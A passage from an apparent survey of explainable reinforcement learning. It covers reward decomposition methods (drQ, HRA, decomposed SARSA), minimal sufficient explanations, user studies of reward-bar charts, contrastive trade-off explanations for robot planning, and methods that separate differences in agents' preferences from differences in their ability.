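$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s_{t+1}, a')$$

It then moves each component towards that component's own reward plus its own value for $a^{+}$:

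$$Q_c(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_{t,c} + \gamma\,Q_c(s_{t+1}, a^{+})\big]$$

All components must use the same $a^{+}$ because the agent can take only one action in the next state. If each component used whichever action suited it best, the sum would describe a future in which the agent takes several incompatible actions at once. An older method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), has this flaw; it was designed to speed up learning, not to provide explanations. Another older rule, decomposed SARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if the agent chose it at random while exploring.

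The table gives the values each rule would reach one step before the junction. The SARSA values are for an agent that explores by going up one time in ten.

| Rule | Lock | Time | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drQ | 50 | −5 | −2 | 43 |
| HRA | 50 | −5 | 0 | 45 |
| Decomposed SARSA | 50 | −5.6 | −1.8 | 42.6 |

Only the drQ row describes what the trained agent will do. HRA combines the speed of the short route with the safety of the long one, and no route offers both. This can also lead to bad choices. For example, if a side door at this point led to the lock in 6 steps without ice, it would be worth 44, but an HRA agent would walk past it towards a junction that it values at 45 but is actually worth 43. The SARSA row mixes the two routes, although the agent always goes right once it stops exploring. Exploring less during training would not solve this, because an explanation also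 needs accurate values for the actions that the agent rejects.

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the table-based version of drQ learns the best policy and the correct value of every component. The proof assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning, including that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Standard proofs rely on each update shrinking the distance to a fixed target, but a component's target moves whenever the overall greedy action changes. Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that the standard argument applies after a finite number of updates. They also built a neural-network version, which the theorem does not cover.

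They compared the neural-network versions of all three rules in a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where they could calculate the true component values. The drQ and SARSA agents learned the best policy, and their component values were close to the true ones. The HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until the run ended. Its component values showed that it avoided the treasure because stepping onto it would end the run, while any other action seemed to leave the agent free to collect both the treasure and some gold.

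The HRA agent pushed against the wall because of the imaginary gold, so an explanation that cites the gold is faithful. But the explanation is false as a forecast, because the agent will never collect the gold. A user who treats component values as predictions needs them to be accurate as well as faithful.

### From differences to reasons

To explain why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to $a_2$, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one set of component values from the other. They call the result a reward difference explanation:

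$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive entry is a reason for the choice and a negative one is a reason against it. For "right" minus "up", the entries are 0 for the lock, +6 for time and −2 for safety. The explanation therefore omits the lock, as Lipton requires. For the agent that loses 80 points for a slip, the safety entry is −8, so the two agents now have different explanations.

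With ten or more components, a full list of differences is hard to read. The minimal sufficient explanation, which Lin and colleagues later adapted for their predicted features, shortens it to two sets of reasons. The disadvantage $d$ is the total size of the negative differences. The positive set, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive reasons whose sum is greater than $d$. A program can find it by adding positive reasons from the largest down until their sum exceeds $d$.

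The negative set, MSX⁻, shows why the positive set has to be so large. It is the smallest set of negative reasons whose total size is greater than $v$, the sum of the reasons in MSX⁺ without the smallest one. At the junction, $d$ is 2 and the time saved outweighs it, so MSX⁺ contains only time. Removing time leaves $v = 0$, and MSX⁻ contains only safety.

Suppose a delivery robot prefers one road to another, with differences in five components: +6 for time, +3 for battery use, +1 for tolls, −5 for safety and −2 for noise.

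1. The disadvantage is $5 + 2 = 7$.
2. Time contributes 6, which is not enough. Adding battery use gives 9, so MSX⁺ is time and battery use. Tolls drop out.
3. Without battery use, the smaller of the two, MSX⁺ would be worth $v = 9 - 3 = 6$.
4. Safety contributes 5, which does not exceed 6. Adding noise gives 7, so MSX⁻ is safety and noise.

The explanation is that the faster, more economical road is preferred despite being noisier and less safe. Here the method omits only one of the five items. If safety made up 6.5 of the same disadvantage of 7 and noise made up 0.5, safety alone would exceed 6 and the explanation would omit noise too.

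The definition needs a small fix for two edge cases. When every difference is positive, Juozapaitis and colleagues write that both sets are empty, but the formula taken literally returns the largest positive reason, because $d$ is 0 and an empty set's sum of 0 is not greater than 0. The formula also gives no negative set when $v$ exactly equals $d$, as with differences of +5, +3 and −5. Ties like this should be rare with learned values, but a programmer has to decide how to handle them.

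Component values can also help developers find mistakes that the total value would hide. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, with a reward split into eight parts. Four of these were shaping rewards, extra points that a designer adds to guide learning, such as points for getting closer to the landing pad. In a typical state near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the minimal explanation consisted mainly of speed and distance, because the shaping rewards had come to dominate the policy almost completely. The researchers also noticed that the HRA agent expected large positive returns from components that can only be penalties, and traced this to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network during training.

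### Studies with reward bars

Researchers usually display component values as a bar chart, with a group of bars for each action. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such charts with 124 people with no background in AI, most of them students. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack an object in one of four areas of the map. A quarter of the sessions showed the bars, a quarter showed saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the network's output, and the rest showed both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

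People who saw both the bars and the saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw bars did significantly better than people who did not (p = 0.012), but the advantage for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Only 8 participants, all of whom had seen the bars, mentioned a fault in the agent. It predicted heavy losses from damaging its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Anderson and colleagues had trained it with decomposed SARSA, so its values still reflected the random attacks on friends that it had made while exploring.

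The prediction results were less encouraging, since accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next and did not improve over time in any group. At one decision, everyone who had only the bars guessed wrong, apparently because the bars did not show how much the agent attended to its own health. At three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Some participants complained that there was too much to take in. Anderson and colleagues showed every bar, and shorter explanations, such as minimal sufficient ones, might have helped.

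In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked the narrower question of whether people can work out an agent's priorities. They ran one study with a highway simulator (127 people after screening) and one with the game Pacman (159 people). Participants compared pairs of reward components, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and judged which one the agent cared about more.

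Half of the groups saw reward bars. Some groups saw a random sample of example situations, and others saw a policy summary from HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks states where the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected return. Bars improved people's judgments in both studies, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway and below 0.001 for Pacman. Without bars, the summary helped only in Pacman (p = 0.002). Adding the summary to the bars did not significantly improve judgments overall, though it may have helped when the options were close. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with bars and a summary identified its priorities 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people with bars and random examples and 18% for those with random examples alone.

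The result is less impressive than it looks. The task was close to reading the answer off the chart, and Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have suited it too well. In Pacman, they had worked out the agents' true preferences partly from the same component values that the bars displayed. The Pacman bars also covered only the action the agent chose, so participants had no foil to compare it with, and the study can't show that contrast helped. The agents also learned with HRA, so their values may have described futures that could not happen. Septon and colleagues checked that HRA did not harm performance on the highway, but that does not test whether each component's value was accurate.

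*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) combined reward bars with the older approach of comparing outcomes. Its program, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its own policy for a few more steps (seven in the studies). The viewer sees this alternative future and the actual one in the same clip, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have gone. COViz can also select the most important clips by comparing the agent's value estimates at the end of each future and keeping the pairs whose estimates differ most.

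In two studies with the highway simulator, participants again ranked an agent's preferences, and they did better with bars and clips together than with either alone. A plausible reason is that people need both the amounts shown in the clips and the contributions shown in the bars to work out a priority. At the junction, a contribution of −2 for safety could mean many slips with small penalties or a few with large ones. Someone who also knows that the expected number of slips is 0.1 can calculate that the penalty for each is 20 points. However, the foil in these studies was always the agent's second choice, which may not be the alternative a user has in mind.

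### What a component value leaves out

An explanation can cite only the reward components that somebody has named. The highway agents lost points for crashing, but the researchers named components only for the three things that earned points. As a result, no explanation could cite avoiding a crash as the reason the car slowed down.

Language models can do some of the naming. In TalkToAgent, Kim and colleagues give a model the code of a reward function and a short description of the system. The model returns new code that keeps the parts separate and names each one. A developer can check that the parts still add up to the original reward, but has to judge whether the names make sense. Algorithms can also search for a split, for example by looking for parts that each depend on only a few features of the state, but they don't name the parts.

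The agent usually has to learn its component values during training. Gajcin and Dusparic nevertheless list reward decomposition among the post-hoc methods, which explain an agent after training, while Septon and colleagues describe it as built into the agent. Both are possible, because anyone with access to the reward components can learn separate component values for a finished policy. These values may predict the policy's returns very well, but the agent did not use them to choose its actions, so they are no longer guaranteed to explain its choices faithfully.

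Even an accurate component value has the ambiguity that Yau and colleagues found in total values. The −2 for safety could come from a 10% chance of losing 20 points or from a certain loss of 2. If the maze had a blue lock and a red lock and the rewards for both counted toward the same component, a value of 50 would not show which lock the agent was after. Pacman's maze contains so many ordinary pills that an agent with no special preferences concentrates on them, although each is worth less than anything else it can eat. A tall bar may therefore reflect many chances to earn a reward rather than a high priority.

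Discounting can make the names misleading. With $\gamma = 1$, the lock cancels out of the comparison at the junction. With $\gamma = 0.95$, opening it is worth about 42.9 on the fourth step and about 31.5 on the tenth. The lock now accounts for 11.4 points of the advantage of "right", and time for only 4.3. A bar chart would show the lock as the main reason for going right, even though both routes open it and "right" just does so sooner.

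Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* by also splitting values by time step. For any outcome a user wants to follow, such as one reward component, they predict the expected amount $O_h$ at each step $h$ after the action. The discounted sum of these amounts, $O_0 + \gamma O_1 + \gamma^2 O_2 + \dots$, is the ordinary value.

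At the junction, "right" would show the lock's 50 points on the fourth step and "up" would show them on the tenth, which makes the reason for the 11.4 clear. The method learns from recorded experience and does not need a simulator. It builds its predictions for $h$ steps ahead from predictions for $h-1$ steps ahead at the next state. These predictions cover all possible futures, whereas the 2018 simulation method followed only the most likely one. The explanation has to stop at some horizon, but for outcomes between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, everything beyond step 100 adds up to less than 0.12. Ruggeri and colleagues also allow an event to serve as the outcome, so the chart can show the probability of a slip separately from its penalty.

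Timing does not reveal which goal the agent is pursuing, though. An approach by Rietz and colleagues (2023), described in Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comes closer. It combines reward decomposition with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level policy chooses a sub-task and a low-level policy carries it out. The combination explains both the policy and its individual actions.

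### Rewards without named parts

Some reward functions have no named parts. When a task is hard to express as a formula, developers can train a neural network to infer the reward from human demonstrations or from people's judgments about which behavior is better. The network takes a state and an action and returns a single number.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, by Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, explains such a network through pairs of short action sequences. Both sequences in a pair start in the same state, and each is shown with its average reward per step. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight receives +4 and one that swerves towards the next lane receives +2, so the user can guess that the reward function penalizes swerving. The method explains the reward function itself, and the program chooses the foil.

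At the junction, such a pair might show four steps of each route. "Right" without a slip averages a reward of $46/4 = 11.5$ per step, and the first four steps of "up" average −1. The user learns that the first sequence earns much more reward, but not whether the reason is the open lock, the shorter route or something unpleasant along the upper one. The user would need many pairs to rule out the wrong guesses.

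Wehner and colleagues therefore put a lot of effort into choosing informative pairs. They score each pair on six criteria:

- a large difference in reward between the two sequences
- similar paths
- variety compared with earlier pairs
- a starting state where the policy strongly favors some actions
- an alternative that earns a high reward, and so is one that a trained agent might plausibly follow
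- short sequences

A weighted sum combines these into one quality score. The best of the three algorithms searches for high-scoring pairs with a tree search, which tries many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. A simpler algorithm deviates from the original path three times and then follows the agent's policy. The third picks actions at random.

The researchers tested the method on a grid that represents a burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. They trained an expert agent on a known reward, recorded 1,000 of its runs and used a neural network to infer the reward from them. A second neural network took the place of a human reader. They trained it on 800 pairs, summarized with 46 hand-made features such as the average distance from an object. It then had to predict the rewards of sequences it had not seen.

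This stand-in learned the most from pairs found by the tree search and much less from random pairs. Even so, the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. The search took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5 for the simpler algorithm. The most useful criterion for choosing pairs was a large difference in reward. Giving more weight to short sequences hardly helped, but Wehner and colleagues warn against applying this result to people, who can't compare dozens of features at once.

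The experiments used only one learned reward function and one environment. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, Wehner's longer thesis version, describes how a person might study the pairs, notice where the reward function differs from what they want, and provide new demonstrations to correct it. No human took part in the experiments, so it remains open whether people can find a flaw in a reward function this way.

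## Explaining trade-offs and differences in preference, 2020 to 2022

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) found in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* that people are better at noticing that a robot's priorities differ from their own when they can see which other plans it could have followed. Their method compares the robot's whole plan with plans that trade off its objectives differently, whereas reward decomposition compares single actions. They had outlined the idea in 2018 in *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*.

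In their example, a mobile robot has to drive through a building to a given location. It should arrive quickly, avoid hitting obstacles and stay out of areas where people work. A planner, a program with a complete model of the task, computes the policy in advance, so the robot does not learn by trial and error.

### Quality attributes

Sukkerd and colleagues call concerns such as travel time and safety quality attributes. These are objectives measured as costs, so less is better. A function $q_i(s,a)$ gives the expected amount of attribute $i$ when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total of

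$$C(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, q_i(s,a)$$

where the $w_i$ are positive preference weights. Because the attributes stay separate in the model, the program can also add up each one alone and report it to the user. The wording depends on what kind of attribute it is:

- Collisions are events, so the explanation gives an expected number, such as 0.8 collisions.
- Travel time has a standard unit, so the explanation gives an amount, such as 10 minutes.
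- Intrusiveness has no unit. The designer assigns penalties to private and semi-private areas, but the sum of these penalties would mean nothing to a user. The explanation therefore counts locations, for example 5 where the robot is not intrusive and 2 where it is somewhat intrusive.

### Searching for an alternative plan

For each attribute, the program looks for a Pareto-optimal plan that improves it and uses that plan as a foil. A foil that was worse in every respect would make the robot's choice look good but wouldn't show the robot's priorities.

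Suppose the robot's plan has an expected total of $D_i$ for attribute $i$. The program sets a target $\theta_i = D_i - \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the smallest improvement worth showing. It also reduces the weight on attribute $i$ to a small value, which gives a new cost function $C^{(i)}$. The target already guarantees the improvement, so the search can mainly minimize the other attributes.

The unknowns in this search are the numbers $x_{sa}$, the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. They resemble the entries of a belief map without the discounting, but here the program solves for them instead of recording them during training. For a task that ends at a goal, the problem is:

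$$\min_{x,\Delta} \sum_{s,a} x_{sa}\, C^{(i)}(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x_{sa} - \sum_{s',a} x_{s'a}\,P(s \mid s',a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is the starting state} \\ 0 & \text{for every other non-goal state} \end{cases}$$

$$x_{sa} \ge 0, \qquad \frac{x_{sa}}{X} \le \Delta_{sa}, \qquad \Delta_{sa} \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_a \Delta_{sa} \le 1$$

$$\sum_{s,a} x_{sa}\, q_i(s,a) \le \theta_i$$

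The equation for each state makes the robot leave that state as often as it enters, except that it leaves the start state one extra time. Another equation, not shown here, makes the robot reach a goal exactly once. The on-off variables $\Delta_{sa}$ allow at most one action per state, and $X$ is a constant at least as large as any $x_{sa}$. The last line enforces the target.

If the weights are all positive, the solution must be Pareto-optimal among policies that don't act at random. Such a policy that did better on one attribute and no worse on the others would also meet the target and have a lower objective value, so the program would have returned it instead.

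Without the on-off variables, the best policy could involve choosing actions at random. Suppose the junction has only its original two exits and the target is at most 0.05 expected slips. A robot that tossed a coin between "right" and "up" would average 0.05 slips and 7 steps, compared with 10 steps for always going up. Sukkerd and colleagues exclude such policies because they are harder to describe and because the robot will make the trip only once. Excluding them turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which can take very long to solve when there are many states.

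The choice of $\delta_i$ determines which foil the user sees. At the junction with the third exit, the agent goes right, which takes 4 steps with 0.1 expected slips. The third exit takes 8 steps with 0.075 expected slips. If the required improvement is 0.01 slips, the program finds the third exit, but if it is 0.05, only "up" qualifies. A search with a target can find the third exit, but varying the agent's weights cannot, because no linear weighting would select it.

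A very small $\delta_i$ may produce a plan almost identical to the robot's own, from which the user learns little about the trade-off, while a large $\delta_i$ may set a target that no plan can meet. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest a soft constraint, which lets the program miss the target by an amount $v_i$ as long as attribute $i$ gets no worse than $D_i$. The penalty for missing the target grows with $v_i$.

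This compromise needs careful tuning because the robot's original plan also satisfies the softened constraints. If the penalty is too weak, the program could return that same plan as the alternative. Sukkerd and colleagues leave the choice of penalty and target to future work.

### Saying that the gain is not worth the loss

A template turns the comparison into a sentence in the robot's voice. The sentence gives the possible improvement, the alternative plan and what would get worse under that plan, and adds that the improvement "is not worth" the deterioration. A picture of each plan appears with the text. If the robot's plan already has the best possible value for an attribute, the explanation reports only that.

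In the paper's main example, the robot takes a roundabout path although a more direct one leads past private offices and dense obstacles. Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, gives numbers for this case:

| | Chosen path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Expected collisions | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Intrusiveness | somewhat intrusive | very intrusive |

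The explanation is that the robot could save a minute by taking the direct path, but that this is not worth the extra collisions and intrusion. A comparison of outcomes would stop at the amounts. The added judgment also tells the user something about the weights, namely that

$$w_{\text{time}} \times 1 \;<\; w_{\text{collisions}} \times 0.2 \;+\; w_{\text{intrusion}} \times (\text{extra intrusion})$$

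This is only one inequality, so the robot may still care a lot about collisions and little about intrusion, or the other way round. At the junction, where only two attributes conflict, the same kind of sentence would reveal more. Going up would avoid 0.1 slips but take 6 more steps, so an agent that goes right must consider a slip less bad than 60 extra steps, while one that goes up must consider it at least as bad. The sentence therefore distinguishes the agent that loses 20 points for a slip from the one that loses 80, although it doesn't give either number.

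The stated preference is faithful, because the planner minimized the weighted cost. The template's phrase "I decided not to do that" is less faithful, because it implies that the robot considered the direct path and rejected it. The program searches for that alternative only when it needs something to compare with the finished plan.

It also chooses the foil itself, and the user may have a different one in mind. Garlan's presentation describes an extension in which the user asks "why not B?" and the planner treats the question as a constraint. For instance, a user might expect the robot to wait until somebody moves an obstacle. The planner would compute the best plan that includes waiting, and the explanation would compare that plan's consequences with those of the original plan. This work was still in progress in 2021.

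### Can people tell when a plan doesn't suit them?

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and excluded 7 for invalid answers. Each participant received a price list to treat as their own priorities, such as $1 for each second of travel time. They then saw three building maps, each with a plan proposed by the robot, and judged whether each plan was the best available at those prices.

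The robot had planned with the participant's prices in half of the 48 scenarios. In the other half, it had used different prices, and a better plan existed. The control group of 49 people saw the robot's path and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw explanations with one to three alternatives.

The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with explanations (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper also describes this as being 3.8 times "more likely" to be correct, which overstates the effect, because odds are not probabilities. Converting the regression coefficients into probabilities for a typical participant and scenario gives a clearer picture:

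| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's plan is the best one | 68% correct | 89% correct |
| A better plan exists | 44% correct | 75% correct |

People without explanations did worse than chance when the plan didn't suit them. Garlan attributes this to a tendency to agree with the robot. These people were about as confident in these cases as in the others, so they had no warning that they were wrong. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

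This result matters in practice because the task resembles a decision that a real user has to make. It is less clear which part of the explanation helped, because no participant saw the alternatives without the sentence about what was "not worth" it. Participants in the control group had to find alternatives on the map and estimate their consequences, while those who saw the explanation could read the amounts and multiply them by their prices. A participant could therefore answer correctly by finding a cheaper plan, without learning anything about the robot's priorities.

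The price lists gave the researchers a correct answer to check against, but they also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because few people know how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid a collision.

### What would change the plan

The weights themselves can be surprisingly hard to interpret. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Quality Attribute Tradeoffs in Automated Planning for Self-Adaptive Systems*, show this with a robot that can choose between two paths. One costs 3.414 units of travel time, 1 of collisions and 3 of intrusiveness. The other costs 4, 2 and 0. To put the attributes on a common scale from 0 to 1, they divide each cost by the highest one that either path incurs and subtract the result from 1:

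| | Time | Collisions | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter path | 0.147 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Longer path | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights of one third, the shorter path scores about 0.215 and the longer one 0.333, so the planner selects the longer path even though it is worse for both time and collisions. In general, it does so whenever

$$w_{\text{intrusion}} > 0.147\,w_{\text{time}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{collisions}}$$

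Saying that the robot "cares equally about all three" objectives would match the weights but mislead the user, because on the chosen scale the two paths differ by a full point in intrusiveness and by only 0.147 in travel time. An explanation by objectives therefore has to include how much the paths differ on each objective as well as the weights.

The inequality also gives a counterfactual explanation, because it shows how much the weights would have to change for the robot to take the other path. Nobody could work this out by hand in a larger task, so Wohlrab and colleagues run the planner repeatedly with different weights and use statistical methods to summarize the resulting plans.

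### What a learned policy lacks

All of this requires a planner with a known model. The search for alternatives uses the transition probabilities $P$, the separate attribute functions $q_i$ and the weights $w_i$, and it can produce a new policy whenever an explanation needs one. An agent trained with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning has none of these, only a single policy trained on a reward that already combines the objectives.

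Reward decomposition can restore part of what is missing by showing what the agent expects from each reward component if it takes a different action and then returns to its usual policy. This is enough at the junction, because the agent cannot turn back. In the building, however, a robot that took one step towards the direct path might turn round at the next opportunity. Its component values would then describe a pointless detour rather than the faster trip the user has in mind.

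Another way to get alternatives is to learn several policies from the start. *TREX* (2026), which develops explanations for multi-objective agents, distinguishes methods that learn one policy for a fixed balance of objectives from methods that learn a set of policies with different trade-offs. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) stores such a set in one neural network. The user inputs the desired trade-off and, without further training, the network returns a policy that it predicts will achieve it.

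A network like this could supply the faster path for the robot's explanation, but the template's claims would be weaker. The planner can establish that no plan is faster under its model, while a learned set contains only the best policies found in training. If the network's prediction was wrong, the explanation might also include a saving that the alternative would not produce.

### Separating preference from ability

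A user with two learned policies may want to know how they differ. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) consider two agents trained on the same task with different weights on the objectives. For example, a car that favors safety might merge behind another vehicle, while a car with different priorities might speed up and merge in front of it. Agents may also behave differently because one of them has not learned the task properly.

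Their method looks for disagreement states, where the policies choose different actions. A program runs policy A until it reaches such a state. From there, it follows each policy separately for $k$ steps and records the two final states, $o_A$ and $o_B$. It then resets the environment and continues with A. Amitai and Amir had introduced this procedure to find differences in ability.

A disagreement in state $s$ counts as one of preference if it meets three conditions. They use $V_A(s)$, the highest action value that agent A has in a state, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and likewise for B:

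$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\max \operatorname{softmax}\big(Q_A(s)\big) + \max \operatorname{softmax}\big(Q_B(s)\big)\Big] > \alpha$$

$$|V_A(s) - V_B(s)| < \beta$$

$$|V_A(o_A) - V_B(o_B)| < \gamma$$

Softmax converts a list of action values into positive numbers that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the highest values. The condition with $\alpha$ therefore requires both agents to clearly favor their chosen actions. The $\beta$ condition requires them to expect about equally good results from the disagreement state, each by its own standards. The $\gamma$ condition requires them to be about equally well off after $k$ steps. If one ends up much worse off, Gajcin and colleagues take this as a sign of lower ability.

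In the earlier example, the agent that loses 20 points for a slip values "right" at 44 and "up" at 40, so softmax gives its choice of "right" a probability of 0.98. The agent that loses 80 points values them at 38 and 40, so its choice of "up" gets 0.88. The average is 0.93, above the threshold of 0.8 that Gajcin and colleagues use. Dividing the values by 50 makes the agents' best values at the junction 0.88 and 0.80, which differ by less than the method's limit of 0.1. After 10 steps both agents are at the open lock, so their final states are equally good. The method would correctly identify a difference in preference.

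The measure of confidence has two weaknesses. First, it averages the agents' scores, so 0.99 and 0.62 would pass the threshold even though one agent is far from certain. Second, it depends on the size of the rewards. If we divide every reward at the junction by 10, both agents behave as before, but their scores fall from 0.98 and 0.88 to 0.60 and 0.55, and the disagreement no longer passes the threshold. Rescaling the action values to between 0 and 1 before applying softmax would not help, because with five actions the highest possible score would be about 0.40.

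### The merging experiment

Gajcin and colleagues tested the method with a simulated car that has to move from the center lane into the right lane, where another car is driving at constant speed. The agent earns 1,000 points for merging and loses 1,000 for crashing. Its reward also includes five weighted features, such as progress along the road.

They trained a safe policy with a weight of 0 on progress and other policies with weights from 1 to 4. For each weight, they also trained a second agent in the same way and a third with only a tenth of the training, which did not learn the task. The table shows how many disagreements the method attributed to preference when comparing the main policy for each weight with each of the others.

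| Weight on progress | Compared with the safe policy | Compared with an agent trained the same way | Compared with a poorly trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

Agents with identical weights and training still disagreed thousands of times, so disagreement alone is not evidence of different priorities. The method filtered out all of these disagreements. It also found no difference in preference between the safe policy and the one with a weight of 1. Their driving confirmed this, as both merged behind the other car, while the policies with higher weights merged in front.

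The results are clean, but they come from one simple environment and one choice of thresholds. The $\gamma$ condition also uses each agent's own values to rate its final state. A poorly trained agent that overestimated these values could be mistaken for a capable agent with different preferences, though this didn't happen here.

### A difference in objectives, reported in states

After finding the relevant disagreements, the method compares the final states that the two policies reach. A statistical test checks whether each state feature differs significantly between them, and a template combines the features that do into an explanation. For a safe policy A and a more aggressive policy B, the explanation is that A prefers states with smaller $x$, $y$, $h$ and $v$ and larger $u$. Here $x$ and $y$ are the car's position across and along the road, $h$ is its heading, $v$ is its speed and $u$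 is its steering angle.

A reader who knows the notation can work out that A ends up farther back and drives more slowly. But the test has not shortened the explanation. The list includes every feature of the agent's own car, and the only other features describe the second car, which drives the same way whatever the agent does.

More importantly, the explanation does not mention an objective. Gajcin and colleagues changed only the weight on progress, so the agents differ because B values progress and A does not. The list of states would equally fit an agent that values progress as much as B does but puts more weight on its distance from the other car. The method thus detects that two agents have different objectives but does not identify which objective differs.

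At the junction, the method might not show any difference between the agents. After 10 steps, both are at the open lock, so their final states don't reflect the ice or the longer route. Separate values for each component would show the difference, but the method uses only total action values. Gajcin and colleagues note that the disagreement data also include the full paths, which later explanations could use.

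### Do people read contrasts between policies well?

The explanation of the merging policies describes A only in relation to B, so a reader who doesn't know how fast B drives learns little from being told that A is slower. The maze experiment by Narayanan and colleagues is relevant here because its contrastive trees described a policy partly by reference to Alice, whose rule participants had memorized.

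Each of the 51 remaining participants answered eight questions, four with complete trees and four with contrastive ones. A small tree had 4 or 5 endpoints and a large one 9 or 10. Narayanan and colleagues tested all four combinations of size:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Rated difficulty | Accuracy, complete and contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete easier (p = 0.002) | 86% and 80% |
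| Small | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.004) | Complete easier (p = 0.011) | 83% and 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.00007) | No significant difference (p = 0.11) | 90% and 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) | 84% and 92% |

Whenever the complete tree was no larger than the contrastive one, people either used it faster or rated it easier. None of the differences in accuracy was significant. But each person answered only one question for each type of tree in each combination, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for small contrastive trees.

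People may have been slowed down by having to read a tree that mixed two kinds of answer, though the researchers suggest that they struggled to keep Alice's rule in mind. Almost all participants (98%) recalled the rule correctly when asked halfway through. The appendix also lists a test of "contrast reference impact", which was not significant (p = 0.60). The paper doesn't describe this test, but it presumably compared questions that required people to look up Alice's rule with questions that gave the action directly. If so, looking up the rule was not what slowed people down.

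Other evidence favors contrast. Narayanan and colleagues cite user studies by Amitai and Amir in which people picked the better of two agents more often after seeing a summary of where the agents disagreed than after seeing a complete summary of each. Unlike predicting one agent's next move, this task requires a comparison.

That distinction limits how far the maze result applies to explanations by objectives. Sukkerd and colleagues' participants judged a trade-off with both plans and their consequences in front of them, and didn't need to memorize anything. The comparison covered only three attributes, however long the path was. The maze result is a more direct reason for caution about the merging explanation, where the reader has to supply the missing policy.

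Even in a trade-off, the differences alone may not be enough. A user who weighs each objective at a fixed rate needs to know only that the direct path saves one minute and adds 0.2 expected collisions and some intrusion. A user who will not accept more than 0.3 expected collisions also needs the totals, because an increase from 0.2 to 0.4 crosses that limit and an increase from 0 to 0.2 does not.

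## A wider list of causes, 2021 to 2024

The methods described so far explain a choice by predicted outcomes, reward components or trade-offs. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, started instead from the causes that people name when they explain one another's behavior. A year later, Gajcin and Dusparic used their list of causes to redefine counterfactual explanations for learning agents. Both papers subsequently appeared in journals, in 2023 and 2024.

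### How people explain behavior

Dazeley and colleagues adapted a network of causes that Böhm and Pfister had drawn up from explanations people gave. Someone who trips and scratches a hand might explain that they are clumsy, that they were afraid of getting hurt, and that they put out a hand to break the fall. They might also say only that they tripped and leave the listener to infer the rest.

The version for learning agents has five factors that can contribute to an action or its outcome. Each factor belongs to a level on a scale of explanation that Dazeley had developed with other colleagues, based on research on animal minds. Higher levels involve more of the agent's intentions and social surroundings.

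| Factor | What it covers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The state as the agent takes it in, including anything it infers | Zero-order: reaction to an input |
| Goal | The goal or objective it is pursuing | First-order: the agent's own intentions |
| Disposition | A temporary internal condition that makes it switch goals or objectives, such as a crossed safety threshold | First-order |
| Event | Something outside its control, such as a slipping wheel or another actor's move | Second-order: the social situation |
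| Expectation | Laws, conventions and other demands that people place on it | Nth-order: culture |

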